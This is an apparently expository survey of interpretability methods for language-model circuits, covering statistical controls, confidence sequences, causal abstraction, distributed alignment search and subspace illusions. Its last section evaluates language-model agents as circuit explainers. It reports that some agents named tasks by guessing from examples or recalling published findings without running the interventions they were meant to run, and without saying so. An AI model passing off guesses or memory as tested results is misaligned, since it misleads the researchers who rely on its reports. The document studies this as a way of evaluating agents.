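Each of the 75 copying circuits outperformed all 100 random circuits it was compared with, giving p = 1/101, or about 0.01. As with MechRL's circuits, this is a weak test, because random edges seldom connect the input to the output. Using random circuits that do connect the two, or small random changes to the candidate circuit, would make the test stronger. The test also doesn't measure whether another search would find the same circuit.

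*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends randomising the network instead. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis methods found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because the researchers deliberately made many comparisons without correcting for them. The equivalent control in interpretability is to run the whole method on networks that can't contain the mechanism:

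1. Run the search on the trained network and record how well the explanation fits.
2. Make B copies of the network with random weights.
3. Repeat the full search on each copy and record how well its best explanation fits that copy.
4. Calculate the p-value as before, counting the random networks that do at least as well.

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, if the trained network scores better than all of them. Repeating the search on each random network is essential because a flexible method can find a good fit in almost any network. Conmy and colleagues used this idea earlier when they tested learned masks on networks with reset weights.

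The Dead Salmons paper tests probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. Probes on the language model BERT told positive from negative film reviews better than chance at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on randomised copies of BERT at any layer. When the task was to identify parts of speech, they did significantly better only at the middle layers. Much of the information was already present in the word embeddings and survived the random layers.

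The same control takes more compute for circuits. The 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or nearly 10 each, so repeating the search on 20 random networks would take about 200 GPU-hours per circuit. Gradient methods would take much less. The control can randomise the whole network, which tests what training as a whole adds, or keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the later layers, which tests what those layers add. Passing either test rules out one kind of false discovery, but doesn't show which of several circuits in the trained network is responsible.

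### Intervals that allow for repeated checks

Researchers often look at the results while an experiment is running and stop when the results seem clear. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is calculated as if the number of trials had been fixed in advance. If researchers check repeatedly and stop at a favourable moment, the interval will miss the true value more than 5% of the time.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts confidence sequences to this problem. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each trial, with at least a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value. The simplest version divides the permitted error δ = 0.05 among all possible stopping points. For a score between 0 and 1, the interval after n trials extends

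b_n = √[log(2/δ_n) / (2n)], with δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²),

on either side of the average. The shares δ_n add up to δ. After 2,000 trials the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the corresponding interval with a fixed number of trials.

A second version gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For each possible average m, it imagines a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that m is wrong:

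K_n(m) = Π [1 + λ_t(Y_t − m)], multiplied over trials t = 1 to n,

where Y_t is the score on trial t and λ_t is the bet, chosen before seeing that score. If m is the true average, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval therefore excludes every m against which the gambler has reached 20.

Asiaee used both versions to evaluate IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small. Patching these heads' clean activations into a corrupted run restored about 96–97% of the behaviour. After 2,000 trials, the margins were about 0.070 with the first version and 0.005 with the second. Establishing that the 13-head circuit restored at least 90% took 1,875 trials with the first version and 102 with the second.

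Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose failures. This would bias a simple average, so each result receives a weight:

w = probability under the original plan / probability under the new plan.

If an intervention has a 1% chance of being chosen under the original plan and a 4% chance under the new one, each of its results gets a weight of 1/4. Asiaee always keeps part of the original plan in the new one. With 70% retained, no weight can exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so a single rare result can't dominate the estimate.

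These intervals account for changes in how researchers test one circuit, but not for choosing the best of many circuits, which is what inflated the gains from repeated layers. Researchers can correct for this choice by dividing δ by the number of candidates. With 10,000 candidates and a fixed number of trials, this makes the simple interval about 1.9 times as wide. Alternatively, they can choose the circuit first and then calculate one interval on new prompts.

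An estimate with a narrow interval can also measure the wrong thing. Restoring only three name mover heads recovered 96% of the behaviour, but a denoising result like this doesn't show that three heads are sufficient for IOI. In another experiment, Asiaee exchanged hidden units between two runs of an image classifier and a compressed version of it. The original and compressed classifiers gave the same answer 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being exchanged, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both figures are valid, but they measure agreement under different sets of interventions.

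### What a report of a circuit should state

Taken together, these studies suggest that a report should include the following details.

| What to state | What others can then check |
|---|---|
| The model, the code that generates prompts, and which prompts the search didn't use | Whether the result holds on new prompts |
| The score, the order of averaging, and all six choices in the ablation test | Which question the faithfulness figure answers |
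| Every search setting tried, including those that returned no circuit | How much the choice of settings affected the result |
| The circuit's size, and its average overlap with circuits from repeated searches | Which edges are stable |
| Agreement with the full model on individual prompts, and the agreement expected by chance | Whether the circuit makes the model's mistakes |
| Results for random circuits and for searches on random networks | Whether the method would have found something anyway |
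| A confidence interval, the rule for stopping, and the number of circuits compared | Whether luck or selection could explain the score |
| The claim being made (influence, sufficiency, role or algorithm), and any other circuits that fit as well | Whether the evidence supports that claim |

Méloux and colleagues suggest measuring overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8. That many repeats would be impractical with a slow search such as ACDC. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three complete searches, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that most of the searches find.

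Mahale proposes listing all the analyses that a competent researcher could defend, and filing a statement in an official document only if a large enough share of them produce it. For IOI, 41% of the analyses produced the most common statement, well below the loosest requirement considered, 80%. The share depends on which analyses are listed, so adding poor methods could keep a correct statement from being filed. Methods with the same flaw could also agree on a wrong statement. The list therefore has to be public, with a reason for including each method.

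## Tests of what the parts compute

A circuit can be faithful and stable, and work on new prompts, without anyone knowing what its parts compute. To find out, researchers propose an algorithm, state which component holds each variable, and check whether changing a component changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

### Causal abstraction and interchange accuracy

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. One possible algorithm computes the partial sum x + y and then adds z. Suppose a researcher claims that a component L holds the partial sum. The test is an interchange intervention in three steps:

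1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and store L's activation.
3. Run it on the base input again with L set to the stored activation.

If the claim is right, step 3 changes the partial sum to 4 + 5 = 9, the network adds the original 3, and the output is 12. If L held something else, the output would usually be different. The last column shows how often the output for each possible content of L would match the algorithm's over all pairs of inputs.

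| What L holds | Output in step 3 | Matches the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The partial sum | 12 | 100% |
| x and y separately, for later components to add | 12 | 100% |
| x only | 9 | 10% |
| y only | 9 | 10% |
| The finished answer | 15 | 10% |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6.7% |

Researchers call this percentage interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For n pairs of a base input b and a source input s,

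IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[N(b; L ← s) = A(b; V ← s)], summed over the pairs.

N(b; L ← s) is the network's output on b with component L set to its value on s. A(b; V ← s) is the algorithm's output on b with variable V set to its value on s. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

The theory behind the test is causal abstraction. It requires a mapping τ that translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

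τ(N(x; I ← i)) = A(τ(x); τ(I ← i))

for every input x and every intervention that sets some part I of the network to a value i. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and intervening on the algorithm. Geiger (2025) uses this theory as a common language for many of the field's methods, including activation patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering.

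A high IIA for L supports the claim that L carries the information in x + y and that later components use it. To show that the network follows the algorithm, another component also has to pass the same test for z, and the two have to pass when both activations are replaced at once. For example, if L's activation comes from the input (4, 5, 6) and the other component's from (7, 8, 9), the output should be (4 + 5) + 9 = 18.

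The researcher also has to check that L doesn't hold x and y separately, because the addition would then happen later than it does in the algorithm. One way is to look for a part of L that carries x alone. If swapping just that part changes the output from 6 to 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, L stores two numbers instead of their sum.

The score also depends on the choice of pairs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory doesn't specify which interventions to test. If y were the same in every base and source input, a component that held only x would score 100%.

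### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a test of whether the output stays the same when it should, which complements the interchange intervention's check for expected changes. The researcher draws one graph of the model and another of the proposed algorithm, and matches each node of the algorithm to a node of the model. Working back from the output, the procedure replaces each matched activation with one from a random input that gives the same value for the corresponding variable. It replaces activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with ones from any random input. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well with all these replacements made at once. In the addition example, the procedure could replace L's activation for (1, 2) with its activation for (0, 3), because both pairs sum to 3, and the output should stay at 6. If L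 held only x, the output would change to 5.

A component that held x and y separately would still give 6, so this replacement can't distinguish it from one that holds the sum. Redwood Research acknowledge that the method tests only which inputs a component treats as equivalent, so it can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis. Vague hypotheses also pass easily. One that treats the whole network as a single step passes automatically, because it allows no informative replacements.

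### Distributed alignment search

Both tests require the researcher to say where the network holds each variable, which is difficult if the variable is spread over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, therefore search for the location with gradient descent. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a rotation R of the activation vector h and swaps some of the rotated coordinates:

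h′ = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_base + P₁Rh_source),

where P₁ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and P₀ keeps the rest. Training adjusts only R, so that as many swaps as possible have the effect that the algorithm predicts. The network's weights stay fixed.

A network with two hidden units shows why the rotation matters. It computes x₁ AND x₂ from

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20° and h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°,

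and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source. Setting x₁ to its source value should change the answer to "true". But swapping h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is still "false", because each hidden unit mixes both inputs. Rotating the hidden vector back by 20° recovers x₁ and x₂ as separate coordinates. Swapping the first of these gives a total of 1.88, and the answer is "true".

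Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a small network that receives four objects and outputs whether (w = x) = (y = z). DAS found coordinates for the two inner comparisons with an IIA of up to 100%, while assigning whole neurons to them reached at most 73%. They then looked for the identity of the first object within the coordinates for w = x, and the IIA was about 50%, which is chance. This network seems to compute the comparison itself, as in the algorithm.

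The same check gave the opposite result in the language model BERT, which the researchers had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS again found a perfect alignment, this time for the variable "the first word entails the second". But a second rotation split those coordinates into parts that carried the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 97–98%. The coordinates stored the two words separately, like x and y in the addition example, so the claim that they represented entailment was too specific despite the perfect score.

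These scores are the best of three runs on the examples used to train the rotation, so they don't show how well the alignments generalise. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends DAS to a larger language model, Alpaca, partly by learning how many coordinates each variable needs.

### The IOI algorithm in GPT-2 small

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, applied an interchange test to the algorithm that Wang and colleagues had proposed for IOI. The test swapped either the name movers' output or the signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. If the algorithm is correct, each swap should change the model's answer. Each of the three runs used 200 prompt pairs.

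| What the test swapped | Unmodified GPT-2 small | Ordinary circuit | Condensed circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers' output | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| S-inhibition signal to the name movers | 0.645 | 0.735 | 0.930 |
| Same kind of swap with heads that have no published role | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The score of 0.995 is weak evidence for the algorithm. By the time the name movers write to the output, the model has already selected a name. Swapping their output transfers a finished answer, so any algorithm that ends with these heads would pass. The S-inhibition signal comes earlier, and changing it has the predicted effect only if the name movers use it to select the name. In the unmodified model, the predicted effect occurred in about two-thirds of cases.

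That is far above the 0.01 for other heads, so it supports the role that Wang and colleagues gave the S-inhibition heads. But changing this variable did not produce the predicted change of answer in over a third of cases, so the algorithm is an incomplete account of the intact model. The name movers may also get the original information by other routes, or other heads may produce the answer. The score counts only changes of answer, so a swap that lowered the logit difference from 3.5 to 0.5 would count as a complete failure.

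Condensation retrains a model so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections. Each round has four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges with EAP-IG.
2. Remove the weakest 30%.
3. Train a low-rank adapter, a small set of additional weights, so that the remaining circuit reproduces the original model's output probabilities.
4. Keep the result if accuracy on the task has fallen by no more than 5 percentage points and the model's perplexity, a measure of its error on general text, has risen by no more than 5%. Otherwise, go back and try a smaller cut.

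Across four tasks and eight models, the condensed circuits were smaller than those from EAP-IG in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit had 24 heads, 17 of which were in the published circuit. The ordinary circuit needed 61 heads for the same accuracy, including 25 of the published ones.

Training didn't reward the S-inhibition heads for passing the interchange test, so their rise to 0.930 isn't a direct result of the objective. Removing other routes could still explain much of the rise. The ordinary circuit also blocks many routes, and it scored higher than the intact model without retraining. Senthil Kumar tried to control for size by cutting the ordinary circuit down to as many edges as the condensed one. The reduced circuit performed at chance in two of three runs. In the third, it scored 0.845 on the interchange test, compared with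 0.965 for the condensed circuit.

The condensed circuit is also part of a different model. Its output on IOI prompts is close to the original's, with a KL divergence of 0.056 compared with 0.50 for the ordinary circuit. But, as Senthil Kumar notes, matching the outputs doesn't constrain how the model computes them. Condensation therefore produced a model that fits the published algorithm better, but it doesn't explain the cases where the original model departs from that algorithm.

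Smaller circuits allow more thorough tests. Senthil Kumar checked every subset of edges in 19 condensed circuits with at most 13 edges each, and found that 11 of the circuits had no smaller faithful subset. In the worst of the other eight, 3 of the 12 edges were enough to be faithful. Senthil Kumar also tested pairs of edges in 48 runs and found an interaction in every circuit, so even in these small circuits the edges don't all act independently.

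### Quantities that a model represents but doesn't use

Researchers often look for a variable by training a probe to predict it from the model's activations. This tests only whether the activations carry information about the variable. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, explain why that isn't enough to show that the model represents it. If someone throws block letters spelling a word into a pond, a good enough instrument might identify the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. On the philosophical account they adopt, an activation represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can misrepresent the feature.

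*Represented Is Not Computed* shows how far the two kinds of evidence can diverge. The study trained three 10-layer transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. The prompt gives N, B and the digit's position D, counting from 0 on the right, and the correct answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B.

For example, 255 in base 16 has the digits 15 and 15, so the answer is 15 for both D = 0 and D = 1. The models got 99.83% of new combinations of N and B right.

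The formula suggests an algorithm that computes B^D, divides N by it, rounds down and takes the remainder. Linear probes seemed to support this. At the token that states D, they recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient N / B^D with an R² of 0.96. Both quantities were much harder to predict directly from N, B and D, with R² values of only 0.25 and 0.50.

The researchers then tested what the output positions read from the D token. They ran the model on one prompt but replaced the keys and values that the output positions received from this token with those from a donor prompt. If the keys and values carried the quotient, a donor with a different N should change the answer. With N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, for instance, a donor with N = 100 would supply a quotient of 6.25 and change the answer from 15 to 6.

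| What differed in the donor prompt | Kept the original answer | Gave the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

So the output positions use this token to determine which digit to find, but don't use the quotient that the probe can read there. Blocking attention to the token gave results consistent with this. Accuracy stayed at 99.75% when the researchers blocked it in layers 4 to 9, but fell to 73% when they blocked it in the first two layers and to 32% in all layers.

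The probes could decode the quotient to a substantial degree even from networks with untrained weights, so much of the information they found didn't come from training. The D token comes after N and B in the prompt, so its activation can mix information from all three, and a linear probe can sometimes extract a related quantity from that mixture.

The interchange result supports the claim that this route carries D. It also counts against one possible algorithm, in which the model computes the quotient at the D token and sends it to the output. It doesn't establish which algorithm the model uses. A sparse circuit with 93.4% accuracy carried N, B and D to the output positions by mostly separate routes. The division could still happen at those positions, but the study didn't examine how the model combines N, B and D there.

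### Alignments that fit too easily

DAS looks for a direction that makes the output change as predicted, so it can find one that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda demonstrated this subspace illusion with three hidden units, where a patch gave the expected output by activating a unit that is otherwise always zero.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that limiting the size of the change doesn't prevent the illusion. If Δ is the difference between the source and base activations and d is a direction of length 1, the patch changes the activation by d(d · Δ), which can't be longer than Δ. In the example with three units, Δ is (4, 0, 4), which has a length of about 5.7. The misleading patch adds (2, 2, 0), which has a length of about 2.8, but it still gives the second unit a value that no real input produces.

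Makelov and colleagues recommend two checks. The first is to repeat the patch without the part of the direction that can't affect the output, which is how they exposed their misleading direction in GPT-2 small. The second is to measure how much activations from real inputs vary along the part that can affect the output. If they hardly vary, the pathway is normally dormant.

Comparing the direction with patching the whole component is less conclusive. The misleading direction had a much larger effect than patching the whole MLP, but *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that the direction Makelov and colleagues validated also outperformed patching the full state at its location.

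*Whose Effect Is It?* also mentions a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. That is reasonable when studying what the network can be made to do, as in steering. But a claim about a component's role is about what it does on ordinary inputs, so it still needs the checks.

A more general objection is that any network fits any algorithm perfectly if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves this under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different activations and that the activations can lead to every possible output. DAS uses rotations, but a network might well encode a variable non-linearly, and Grant and colleagues describe a broader version that allows any invertible transformation.

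In the addition example, a complex enough mapping can work like a lookup table if every input leaves a distinct activation. It can assign the label "partial sum 3" to the activation for (1, 2, 3), however the network uses that activation. When the test sets the partial sum to 9, the mapping can select an activation that makes the network output 12. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. In experiments, non-linear mappings reached an IIA of over 80% even in networks with random weights.

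The proof doesn't apply if the mapping is restricted to linear functions, but the test can then miss variables that the network encodes in other ways. Linear mappings can also give misleading scores. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks that performed at chance. It couldn't raise the IIA of small networks, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. An alignment is therefore more convincing if the same search fails on a network with random weights and the alignment works on inputs that the search didn't use.

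Even then, several algorithms may pass, as Méloux and colleagues found in their XOR network. Researchers making an algorithmic claim should therefore report which alternatives they tested and how well their preferred algorithm scored.

### Language-model agents as circuit explainers

Stating a role and designing an experiment to test it takes a person much longer than running a circuit search. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave this work to language model agents. Their benchmark contains 84 circuits from InterpBench, with 163 components whose roles follow from the programs the models implement. The agent receives a circuit and a few examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it observes activations, proposes a role, writes code for an intervention to test it, and revises the proposal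 if the test fails, up to three times. It then chooses one of five role labels, writes a description, and says what task the whole circuit performs.

Two language models graded the descriptions and tasks, and the lower grade counted. For a sample of 17 components, people rated the soundness of the agents' plans for testing their hypotheses.

| Model | Correct role label | Description (0–1) | Correct task | Code ran without errors | Test plan (0–2) |
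|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

The role labels are easier to guess than they look. Based on the counts, attention heads and MLPs appear to have separate sets of labels. If so, always choosing the most common label for each kind of component would be right 64% of the time. The descriptions are a better test, and even the best average score on them was only 0.59.

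The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, and their problems came mostly in validation. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code failed, often because of errors in handling arrays or using the software tools. Claude Sonnet's code usually ran, but its tests often covered only part of the hypothesis. For example, one agent proposed that an MLP detects spam by combining information from earlier words, but planned to test only whether the MLP matters for spam.

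A correct explanation doesn't show that the agent tested it. On 31 of the tasks, Khan and colleagues compared their agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent using the same language model. Both identified the task 76.7% of the time, but Claude Code intervened on the model under study in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model.

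The agents also explained a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a model trained in the ordinary way. Human judges rated Claude Sonnet's descriptions correct for 8 of the 10 components and GPT-5.4's for 6. Gemini got only 1 right and 7 wrong, because it often assumed that a component with the answer in its activations helped to produce it. *Represented Is Not Computed* warns about this error.

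Agents can also repeat published findings from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tests an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six circuits from earlier papers. The agent averaged 14 tool calls per component but did no better than the same model given a fixed set of results in a single prompt. Like GPT-5, the model could recall the IOI circuit when asked directly. This recall would have been easy to miss, because the model hadn't mentioned recognising the task during the analysis and its explanations contained mistakes.

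To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. The agent's accuracy on IOI changed little until more than 70% of the mixture was noise, and then fell sharply. The agent must therefore have used the results to some extent, but memory or patterns that were still visible could explain why moderate noise had little effect. Khan and colleagues reduced the risk of agents relying on memory by excluding IOI from their benchmark and choosing a Llama circuit published after the models' reported training cutoffs.

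Published explanations aren't always a reliable standard. Earlier work had labelled one head in a Pythia model a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support the label. When the researchers checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

One proposed measure needs no published labels. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good explanation should group heads that can replace each other. For IOI, the groups from the original paper scored 0.21 on this measure, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and random groups scored −0.28. The measure only tests whether heads belong together, so the agent could correctly group two interchangeable heads and still describe both wrongly.
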